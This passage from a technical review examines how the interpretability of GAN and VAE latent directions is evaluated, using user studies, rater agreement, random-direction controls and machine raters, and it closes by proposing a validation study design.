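where $i$ runs over the pixels and black counts as 0. The images match when $d$ is at most 0.1. If the participant has already found the right shape, size and angle for an upright square ten pixels wide, its horizontal position can be off by one pixel at most. The screen shows the distance as a percentage of agreement, so participants always know whether they are getting closer.

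Ross and colleagues derive four measures from the software's record of every movement. Completion rate is the share of questions solved. Response time is the time spent on each question. Slide distance is the total movement of the sliders, measured in full slider widths. Error over time is the mean squared difference between the two images, summed over the time the participant works. Participants also rate the difficulty from 1 to 7.

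As a baseline, Ross and colleagues used a simpler single-dimension task, modelled on existing tests of how well people understand classifiers. The participant sees one image and says whether a particular latent dimension is low, medium or high in it. The screen also shows either exemplars (eight sample images for each level) or traversals (rows of seven images in which only that dimension changes). Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

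Ross and colleagues deliberately made the baseline violate their design principles. It shows one dimension at a time, separates the explanation from the question, and gives feedback only after each answer. Their comparison can therefore show that interactive reconstruction works better, but not which of these differences causes the improvement.

### Results on synthetic data

The first experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a dataset of curves with 64 points each. Every curve in Sinelines is a straight line plus a wave:

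$$x_t=z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5)$$

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

Each dataset had three models, each with five latent dimensions. The first was an autoencoder, which learns only to compress and reconstruct data, so nothing encourages it to organise its code. The second was a VAE. The third, the ground-truth model, uses the true factors as its code, so it is perfectly disentangled.

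Ross and colleagues recruited 90 crowd workers, 15 for each combination of dataset and task. They counted the exemplar and traversal versions of the baseline as separate tasks, so only 30 workers did interactive reconstruction. Each of them used all three models in random order and answered five questions per model. In the table, higher is better for DCI disentanglement, MIG and completion, and lower is better for the rest.

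| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Completion | Difficulty | Error over time | Slide distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 55.8 | 13.6 | 81 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.2 | 60.1 | 12.8 | 97 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 49 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.9 | 163.5 | 7.5 | 99 |
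| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.1 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 53 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 52.0 | 5.8 | 70 |

Ranking the models by completion rate gives the same order as DCI and MIG on both datasets. The gap between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model is large and statistically clear. The VAE's place between them is less certain. Ross and colleagues required a p-value below 0.00011 because they ran 435 statistical tests, but comparing the VAE's completion rates with the other models' gave p-values of 0.0009 to 0.006.

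In a pilot study, three graduate students thought aloud as they worked. One named all five dimensions of the dSprites ground-truth model during the first question. With the VAE, two sliders that moved the figure diagonally confused the same student. Another student soon found the Sinelines VAE's sliders for slope and height but had trouble with the ones that changed the wave. The VAE's DCI score was 0.40 on both datasets, but workers rated it almost as hard as the autoencoder on dSprites and almost as easy as the ground-truth model on Sinelines. The students' experiences may explain this difference.

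### Why the simpler task failed

The single-dimension task did not clearly separate the models. With exemplars, workers answered 61% of the dSprites questions correctly for the autoencoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the ground-truth model. On Sinelines, they answered 81% correctly for the autoencoder, 67% for the VAE and 65% for the ground-truth model.

People could answer by finding the group of examples that looked most like the image, without working out what the dimension did. The autoencoder's high and low examples on Sinelines varied little, which sometimes made matching trivial. Matching was harder with the ground-truth model because a wave with a phase near 0 looks almost the same as one with a phase near $2\pi$. The low examples came from the 1st to 5th percentiles and the high ones from the 95th to 99th, so low and high phases were only 2% to 10% of a cycle apart. Changes in frequency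 are also nearly invisible when the amplitude is small.

The circular phase does not cause this problem in interactive reconstruction, because any slider setting that produces the right curve counts. The autoencoder's lead over the ground-truth model had a p-value of 0.003, which is above the corrected threshold. The safer conclusion is therefore that the simpler task failed to detect a real difference, rather than that it reliably ranks models in the wrong order.

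### How far the agreement with DCI and MIG goes

Each dataset had only three models, so a score that ranked them at random would match the order of the completion rates one time in six. Two of the three were extreme cases, chosen because one should be easy to understand and the other hard. Most reasonable scores would put them in the right order. DCI and MIG both did, so the experiment cannot show which is the better predictor.

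On dSprites, even reconstruction error on new images ranks the models in the same order as people's performance. The error was 6.5 for the autoencoder, 8.1 for the VAE and 8.9 for the ground-truth model, so people did better with the models that reconstructed images worse. Reconstruction error is not a plausible measure of interpretability, and the pattern disappears on Sinelines.

The metrics and completion agree less well on the sizes of the differences between models than on how the models rank. On dSprites, MIG rises by 0.06 from the autoencoder to the VAE and completion rises by 0.36, while a further gain of 0.91 in MIG comes with a gain of only 0.24 in completion. The pattern is weaker for DCI. Two entangled models might therefore have nearly the same MIG, but users would notice a large difference between them. Even with the ground-truth model, which has perfect scores, workers failed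 a quarter of the dSprites questions.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2019 study by Abdi and colleagues, in which disentanglement metrics were inconsistent with a qualitative study of learned representations.

The human measures also conflict. On dSprites, workers solved over three times as many questions with the VAE as with the autoencoder, but their error over time was slightly worse (60.1 against 55.8). This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.3). It could also arise because error over time keeps growing while someone works, so a person who keeps trying a hard question can accumulate more error than someone who gives up. Dividing each model's mean error by its mean time gives 0.62 per second for the VAE and 0.69 for the autoencoder, so the VAE does better by this measure.

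On Sinelines, participants took less time and had a shorter slide distance with the VAE than with the ground-truth model, though neither difference was statistically significant. Combining these measures into one human-task score therefore means deciding how much weight to give speed and effort relative to success, the same problem that other composite scores have.

### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The only ground-truth factor for these images is the digit itself, so none of the models has a DCI or MIG score. Ross and colleagues recruited another 105 crowd workers, 15 for each of seven models. Each worker used one model and answered seven questions.

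They tested an autoencoder, a VAE, InfoGAN, β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. The semi-supervised model received the digit labels during training and had a separate control for choosing the digit.

| Model | Dimensions | Completion | Difficulty | Error over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 | 21.3 |
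| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The completion rates fall in roughly the order researchers would have expected from results on synthetic data. Ross and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models more interpretable on real data. The clearest difference is the semi-supervised model's advantage over the autoencoder. Much of that advantage probably comes from the digit control, which all ten participants in a separate think-aloud study mentioned in some way.

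InfoGAN was the only GAN in the study, and its result is hard to interpret. Its completion rate of 0.51 is in the middle, but its error over time is the worst of the five models with five dimensions. With 15 workers and a standard deviation of 0.31, the 95% confidence interval for its completion rate runs from about 0.34 to 0.68, which includes the rates of the autoencoder, the VAE and β-TCVAE. InfoGAN's targets also came from the distribution used in training, while the other models' targets came from the codes of real test images. Since InfoGAN had no disentanglement score, the study does not test whether DCI or MIG predicts how well people can use a GAN.

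Ross and colleagues also excluded workers who solved none of the seven questions, partly because some had not noticed that they could choose the digit. They kept 88% of the workers who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder. If we count every excluded worker as having solved nothing, the completion rate falls from 0.71 to 0.62 for the semi-supervised model and from 0.35 to 0.15 for the autoencoder. The exclusions made the difference between these two models look smaller than it was. They could also change the order of models with similar completion rates, such as the VAE and InfoGAN.

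The think-aloud participants, all students, gave their own names to the sliders. For the semi-supervised model, several independently wrote "thickness" or "rotation", and most sliders got a name from nearly everyone. On average, only 20% of participants could name a given autoencoder slider. Names for β-TCVAE's sliders often described one digit turning into another, such as "3-5-6", which suggests that style and digit were still entangled.

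Doubling the dimensions from five to ten hardly changed the semi-supervised model's completion rate. One reason may be that several of the ten sliders did almost nothing, and participants labelled them "nothing" or "ignore". But when students rated their agreement that they understood many of the dimensions, the average fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Completion can apparently stay high when people feel they understand less, although the completion rates and the ratings come from different people, and only five students rated each version.

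### Understanding or blind search?

People could succeed by moving the sliders until the agreement percentage rises, without understanding what the sliders do. Some participants did this with the autoencoder, and one said it took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. If everyone worked this way, completion would measure how easily people find a solution by trial and error.

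Ross and colleagues reply that blind search should work best for models that can produce only a narrow range of images, because there are fewer to search through. They use reconstruction error as a rough guide to this range, since a model that reconstructs new images well must be able to produce a wide range. On MNIST, β-TCVAE has a higher reconstruction error than the semi-supervised model (25.4 against 20.8), so it should have been easier to search, but people did worse with it. On Sinelines, the ground-truth model can produce every curve exactly and still had the highest completion rate.

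This argument deals with the size of the search but not with its shape. Suppose an image differs from the target by $a$ in one factor and $b$ in another, and the visible error is $a^2+9b^2$. If each slider controls one factor, a person can set the first slider to its best position, then the second, and be done in two adjustments. If a 45-degree rotation mixes the factors, the error in terms of the sliders' distances $u$ and $v$ from their correct positions is

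$$5u^2+5v^2-8uv.$$

The best position for the first slider is now $u=0.8v$, and the best position for the second is then 80% of that. It takes about a dozen adjustments, instead of two, to bring both sliders within a tenth of the second slider's starting distance from the target. A disentangled code can therefore be much easier to search, even for someone who never learns what either slider does.

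What people said and how they improved are better evidence that they understood the model than completion rates, which would not be enough on their own. Students who understood the sliders knew in advance which one to move and in which direction, and often needed only one pass through the list. Crowd workers improved most consistently between the early and later questions with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, and sometimes got worse with the autoencoders. The agreement between names that people chose independently is also hard to explain by blind search.

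The agreement percentage has another weakness. Eight of the ten students commented that it did not match their own sense of similarity. For MNIST, the percentage was the intersection over union (IoU) of the two digits, and a question counted as solved at 75%. Moving a handwritten 1 sideways by the width of its stroke reduces the agreement to zero, though the two images look nearly identical. Ross and colleagues suggest trying a perceptual distance instead.

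### Faces, animals and more sliders

Two later studies used versions of the task with StyleGAN2. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to rebuild generated faces with one to ten sliders, which controlled the leading GANSpace directions. The target was always the starting face with each slider moved by a random amount, so an exact solution existed. The researchers did not show participants the agreement percentage because those in the earlier study had sometimes looked only at that number and ignored the sliders.

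Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%. People also became less accurate and were more likely to give up. They rated individual sliders as less interpretable when there were more of them, although the generator was the same. This may be partly because each added slider controlled a direction with less variation. Dang and colleagues found that five to ten sliders could already be difficult to use, and recommended showing three to five at a time.

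They also compared plain sliders with sliders that show five preview images. The previews reduced the number of actions by an estimated 17%, and people used them to decide which slider to move next instead of working down the list. But speed and final accuracy did not differ significantly. An interactive score thus depends on the interface as well as the generator, and measuring only time and accuracy can miss some of the interface's effects.

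*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this preview interface with a new one that lets the user pick a region of the latent space, then offers directions calculated for that region. In a pilot study, 15 students rebuilt six pictures of wild animals with each interface, using eight dimensions in both. Accuracy was similar, but the new interface took more actions and time. As with MNIST, some images looked closer to the target than others despite a larger measured distance. Participants also said that sliders that changed several features at once were harder to interpret.

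Neither study calculated DCI or MIG, or compared generators with different degrees of disentanglement, so neither shows whether these scores predict what people can do with a modern GAN. Dang and colleagues suggest varying disentanglement and slider design in the same experiment.

A full test would also have to handle the large number of latent dimensions. Ross and colleagues expect that tens or hundreds of sliders may overwhelm people, and suggest testing smaller groups of dimensions. A researcher who tested only the five best entries of W would learn little about the other 507. Testing all of them in groups of five, with 15 people per group and one group per person, would take more than 1,500 participants for a single generator.

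## Why agreement with human judgement is hard to establish

Having people use every dimension of a generator is rarely practical, so researchers usually show them a few images that illustrate a dimension and ask whether it has a clear meaning. If an automatic score agrees with the answers, the researchers treat the score as validated. But the answers also depend on how the researchers chose the images, who the raters were and what the raters had to do.

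### Patterns along random directions

The best evidence that such answers can mislead comes from a study of BERT, a language model that converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took one of these numbers at a time, collected the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values, and looked for something the sentences had in common. For number 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking out an object. On average, each number seemed to have 2.5 different meanings across four datasets.

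The researchers also tested random directions, each of which mixes all 768 numbers in random proportions. Nobody would expect such a mixture to have its own meaning. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a single number, a random direction or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
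| Single numbers | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The middle row removes most of the evidence that BERT's individual numbers have meanings. That evidence would have looked strong if the study had compared only the first and last rows. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two rows runs from about −22 to 19 percentage points, and single numbers could still have a modest advantage.

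Some of the patterns were imaginary. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the sets of randomly drawn sentences, and the six annotators differed widely, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. But most of the sentences along random directions probably had something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster. When they do, the pattern is a property of the cluster, and we learn little from it about the direction.

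The same problem could affect the labels of a GAN's units, because researchers often choose a unit's label by looking at the images that activate it most. A control could mix the units of a layer in random proportions, treat each mixture as a unit, and measure how often people find a label for it. If people label mixtures as often as real units, the labels are not evidence that single units are special.

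For directions in latent space, the control has four steps:

1. Draw random directions in the same space as the directions under test. In Z, every direction can be equally likely. In W, where the codes vary more along some directions than others, the difference between two random codes is a better choice.
2. Move the same starting codes along both kinds of direction, with step sizes that change the images by the same average perceptual distance. Otherwise, raters may prefer whichever directions have larger effects.
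3. Shuffle all the directions and ask the same questions about each, without telling raters which kind they are seeing.
4. Compare the two rates, and report the difference as well as the rate for the directions under test.

Another control, which corresponds to the random sentences used with BERT, moves each starting code in a different direction. The examples then have no change in common, so any shared change that raters report is imaginary.

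Voynov and Babenko asked raters to judge both learned and random directions in a GAN. The raters found the learned directions much more interpretable on handwritten digits but hardly more so on celebrity faces. They had to see one consistent effect across ten starting codes, which is harder than finding something that ten sentences share. This may be why they rated random directions so much lower than raters did in the BERT study. People can reject random directions in a GAN, but a high rating means little unless we know how random directions were rated on the same images.

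### Different words for the same change

Annotators may see the same change and describe it differently. If one writes "cosy" and another writes "warmer lighting", a program that compares words will count this as a disagreement. A fixed list of labels avoids this but misses concepts not on the list. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues tried to solve both problems in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* by building the list from annotators' own descriptions.

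In one study, researchers used BigGAN trained on photographs of places. For each of 64 random codes, they searched for 20 directions that changed the image while disturbing a chosen layer of the generator as little as possible, which tends to limit the change to a few features. They applied the resulting 1,280 directions to four kinds of scene (cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets), producing 5,120 pairs of images. For each pair, an online worker described in one or two sentences how the second image differed from the first. A typical cleaned description was "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold".

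The cleaned descriptions contained 2,800 different terms, of which only 1,372 appeared more than once. To find a direction for each word, the researchers assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building". They then solved

$$\min_E\;\lVert AE-D\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert E\rVert^2.$$

Each row of $A$ represents one description, with a 1 for every word it contains, and the matching row of $D$ is the direction the worker described. Each row of $E$ is the unknown direction for one word. The second term keeps these directions short, so that a rare word does not get an extreme one. If one worker wrote "snow" for direction $d_1$ and another wrote "snow, dark" for $d_2$, the solution without this term would be $d_1$ for "snow" and $d_2-d_1$ for "dark".

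Researchers tested whether the labels applied to new images by showing people a word, an unedited image and four edited versions of it. One version was edited using that word's direction, and the other three using the directions of other words. Five people answered for each of three new latent codes, giving 15 answers per word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

When Schwettmann and colleagues tested a direction on the same type of scene it was learned from, people chose correctly 66% of the time. Accuracy fell to 39% when the direction was learned from one type of scene and tested on another. They write that people still recognised the concept "a majority of the time" in this harder test, but an average of 39% does not support that. How well a label holds up depends heavily on which images it is tested on, as it did for BERT's number 221.

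They also report that 94% of words did better than chance within a scene type. But with only 15 answers, a meaningless direction has a 54% probability of beating the 25% chance rate by luck. If every meaningful word beat chance, about 13% of the vocabulary could be meaningless and the overall figure would still be 94%. The *Supplemental Materials for Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021) gives separate results for the most frequent words. People recognised attributes (mostly colours and lighting) 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometry (such as a change of angle) 47%. A generator whose directions mainly changed colour would therefore have an advantage in this test.

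The study also compared the selected directions with GANSpace's and with random ones. It used 600 directions of each kind, with ten descriptions per direction. BLEU measures how many words and phrases the descriptions share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meanings. Higher values mean more agreement.

| Directions | Different words used | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
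| GANSpace | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Selected | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

Annotators agreed most about random directions according to BLEU, but most about the selected directions according to BERTScore. This may be partly because people used fewer different words for random directions, so they chose the same ones more often. Random directions scored higher than GANSpace on both measures, so agreement between descriptions is weak evidence that a direction is interpretable. A test on new images is more convincing, but it also needs random directions for comparison, and the test here included none.

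### Who the raters are

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) propose the Manifestation Unit, a structured record of what one component of a network does. They created these records for the 512 latent dimensions of a VAE trained on celebrity faces. A chat system then used the records to answer users' questions, such as which dimensions relate to smiling. Raters with different levels of expertise scored the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

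When raters scored written answers about a VAE, beginners gave an average of 4.17, intermediate raters 4.11 and experts 3.76. The gap between beginners and experts was largest for correctness (4.29 against 3.63) and smallest for specificity (4.23 against 4.05). Experts may be better at noticing errors, or they may just use the scale more strictly. Because the raters judged answers rather than the VAE's dimensions, the study doesn't show whether experts would find the dimensions less interpretable. But the overall gap of 0.41 points between beginners and experts could easily be larger than the difference between two generators.

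The raters also agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.02 over the seven qualities. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to systematic differences between levels of expertise, and point out that two raters' scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time.

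Neither argument is convincing. Two raters gave the same score 32% of the time and differed by at least two points 22% of the time, so the average squared difference between their scores must be at least 1.3. Differences between the three groups' averages account for only about 5% of that, although raters' individual habits within each group may account for more. When most scores are high, raters will also often be within one point of each other by chance. If they ignored the answers and scored at random, with a 35% chance of a 5, 35% of a 4, 25% of a 3 and 5% of a 2, they would give the same score 31% of the time and be within one point 76% of the time.

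Ratings of GANs from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar raters. Voynov and Babenko's raters worked in machine learning or computer vision, whereas BigGAN's annotators were online workers. Within a study, every rater should see examples from every generator, so that a strict rater lowers all the generators' scores equally.

### Ratings, predictions and real work

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposes three levels of evaluation. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) lists them as real people doing real tasks, real people doing simplified tasks, and proxy measures without people. Most studies of GANs with human participants use simplified tasks, but these tasks measure different things.

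A rating measures whether people believe they understand a direction. In a prediction task, they have to show they understand it by predicting what the model will do in a new case. The BigGAN test with four edited images is an example. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports another, on features that a sparse autoencoder found in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the language model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Three annotators read an explanation of a feature and chose which of two similar texts activated it. With the best method's explanations, they were right for 43.67 of 50 features on average, compared with 25 for guessing.

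People can fail a prediction task because an explanation is badly written, even if the feature has a clear meaning. They can also predict a feature's effects correctly and still be unable to do anything useful with it. Suppose all of one generator's directions adjust the background in different, easily recognised ways. People would rate them highly and predict their effects well, but a portrait editor could not use them to remove someone's glasses. Suppose a second generator has a direction that removes glasses but also lightens the hair slightly. People might rate that direction lower, but the editor could use it and then correct the hair.

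Different tasks can also rank real models differently, as Ross and colleagues' two tasks did with the Sinelines models. An automatic score that agrees with one task might therefore disagree with another, and so might a composite score with weights fitted to ratings. Using a model in real work is the most relevant test but also the slowest, and the results depend on the job because a fashion photographer and a medical researcher may need different factors from the same generator.

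### Machines as raters

Human evaluation is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues note that an earlier study of nine image classifiers cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. Their replacement, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), automates the task used in that study. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly, others that activated it weakly, and two new images, then chose which new one activated the unit more.

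The MIS makes this choice by comparing images with DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity trained partly on human judgements. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of examples $E$. The new images $q^+$ and $q^-$ activate the unit strongly and weakly, as do the example sets $E^+$ and $E^-$. The probability of a correct choice is then

$$p=\sigma\Big(c\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big),$$

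where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $c$ is a constant fitted to the human answers for 5% of the units. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across units. Because the human answers were noisy, even a perfect score would have reached a correlation of only about 0.82. To test new predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues selected the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each of two classifiers, and recruited 236 people to do the task. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones and worse on the low-scoring ones.

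They then computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 classifiers. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The average MIS of one network rose sharply at the start of training and then fell slowly as accuracy improved. But it was already well above chance before training, so an untrained network's score is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing.

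Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested machine raters on features of a small language model. Without a written explanation of the feature, the rater sees five short texts, four of which activate it, and has to find the fifth. People were right 65% of the time across 56 features, against 20% for guessing, and the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well on mostly the same features. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. A much faster method, which compares texts with a small network instead of a language model, agreed less well with people. The human raters were the researchers themselves, so other people might agree less with the machines.

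Schwettmann and colleagues also tried a machine rater on their GAN. For each of the 20 most frequent words in each type of scene, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish images edited with that word's direction from images edited with others. The classifiers' average accuracy was 73% to 80%, depending on the scene, against 50% for guessing. They take this as further evidence that the vocabulary works on new images. But for individual words, the classifiers' accuracy often differed from people's. For "table" in kitchens, the classifier was right 77% of the time and people only 13%. For "arch" in markets, the classifier was right 62% of the time and people 100%. Across all 80 combinations of word and scene, the correlation between classifier and human accuracy is only about 0.2.

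| Machine rater | What it judged | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| MIS | Units in image classifiers | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Features of a language model | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller language model | Features of a language model | 0.64 |
| Text similarity | Features of a language model | 0.48 |
| Linear classifier | Word directions in BigGAN | 0.2 |

Only the last row is about a GAN. The low figure is partly due to noise, since the classifier's accuracy for each word comes from about 26 images and the human accuracy from 15 answers. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of each edit, so it could use differences that people would not notice or connect with the word.

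Language models that rate quality directly have other biases. In the Manifestation Unit study, the answers about the VAE received an average of 4.60 from Claude-Opus, 4.25 from GPT-5.1 and 4.01 from people. Chouman and colleagues say that the models and people ranked the seven qualities in the same order, but GPT-5.1 put correctness last and people put it third.

A machine rater can also give high scores when there is little to understand. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several automatic evaluations, even though their directions stayed close to their random starting values during training. The scores therefore depended only weakly on the learned directions. This is the same problem as in BERT, with a machine in place of the annotator. Shi and colleagues add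 that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well.

GAN scores probably have this problem too, because Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor could identify random directions that people found meaningless. Any machine rater for a GAN should therefore also score random directions and an untrained generator.

The methods should carry over to GANs better than the numerical results. One could compute the MIS for a generator's unit from generated images that activate it strongly or weakly, and for a direction by comparing how images change in before-and-after pairs. Either version would need its own human study, because people may find changes in a face easier or harder to follow than the patterns that activate a classifier's units. The link between accuracy and the MIS may not carry over, since a GAN doesn't classify images. GAN Dissection found the opposite trend, with more units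 matching a concept as image quality rose, although that count measures something different from the MIS.

### A validation study for GAN scores

The studies above suggest one possible design, described in the table, for a convincing test of whether a score predicts how well people understand a generator's directions.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Generators | 60: five architectures, three image collections, four training runs of each combination |
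| Held-out generators | 28: all those with one of the architectures or one of the image collections |
| Directions per generator | 40 under test, 20 random, 10 inconsistent |
| Raters | 350, including about 100 with experience in image editing |
| Questions | One per generator for each rater, so five answers per direction |
| Agreement between raters | Krippendorff's alpha for ratings, split-half correlation for generators |
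| Main result | Rank correlation between the score and human accuracy on the held-out generators |

Researchers should choose the directions to test by a fixed rule, such as taking the leading 40 from GANSpace, because hand-picked directions would make every generator look good. All directions should change the image by the same average perceptual distance. For the inconsistent ones, each example moves along a different direction.

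A rater first sees a direction's effect on six images, then gets a new image with four edited versions and picks the one edited along the same direction. This choice requires no words, so differences in vocabulary do not affect it. Half of the new images should differ clearly from the examples, such as older faces after six young ones, to test whether the effect carries over. Afterwards, the rater says how clear the change was and describes it. These clarity ratings can be compared with how accurately raters picked the matching edit, and the ratings for the inconsistent directions show how often raters report a change that isn't there.

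It is better to test many directions with a few raters each than a few directions with many raters. If accuracy varies between directions as much as it did between the frequent BigGAN words, 200 answers would give a generator's average accuracy with a standard error of about 0.05 when spread over 40 directions, and 0.08 when spread over ten. The study should also report the difference in accuracy between the tested and random directions, which has a standard error of about 0.08 in this design. If accuracy is the same for both, people are recognising obvious changes, and the method that chose the directions has added nothing.

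To compute the split-half correlation, the researchers divide the raters and the directions into halves, compute each generator's accuracy in each half, and correlate the results. This shows how well any score could do. For example, if the generators' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.10, an error of 0.05 would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.9.

The researchers can use the other 32 generators to choose attributes, thresholds and weights, but must fix these before looking at the held-out results. Holding out a few random training runs would be too easy a test, because runs of the same architecture on the same images resemble each other. With 28 independent generators, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.85. The real interval will be wider because the runs are similar, so the analysis should resample whole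 combinations of architecture and image collection instead of single generators.

The score should also predict human accuracy better than FID does, since people may find clearer images easier to judge. A machine rater could replace people in later studies only if, given the same questions, it reproduced both the ranking of the held-out generators and the gap between tested and random directions.

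Answering 60 questions should take a rater about half an hour, so training the generators would probably cost more than paying the raters. A smaller follow-up could then test the score on real editing work. The researchers would take six held-out generators, two each with high, middling and low scores, and ask 12 experienced editors per generator to make the same ten changes to a set of portraits. Other people would judge the results without knowing which generator produced them. Six generators are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but if the editors did no better with the two highest-scoring generators than with the two lowest, the score would be a poor guide for choosing a generator for editing portraits.
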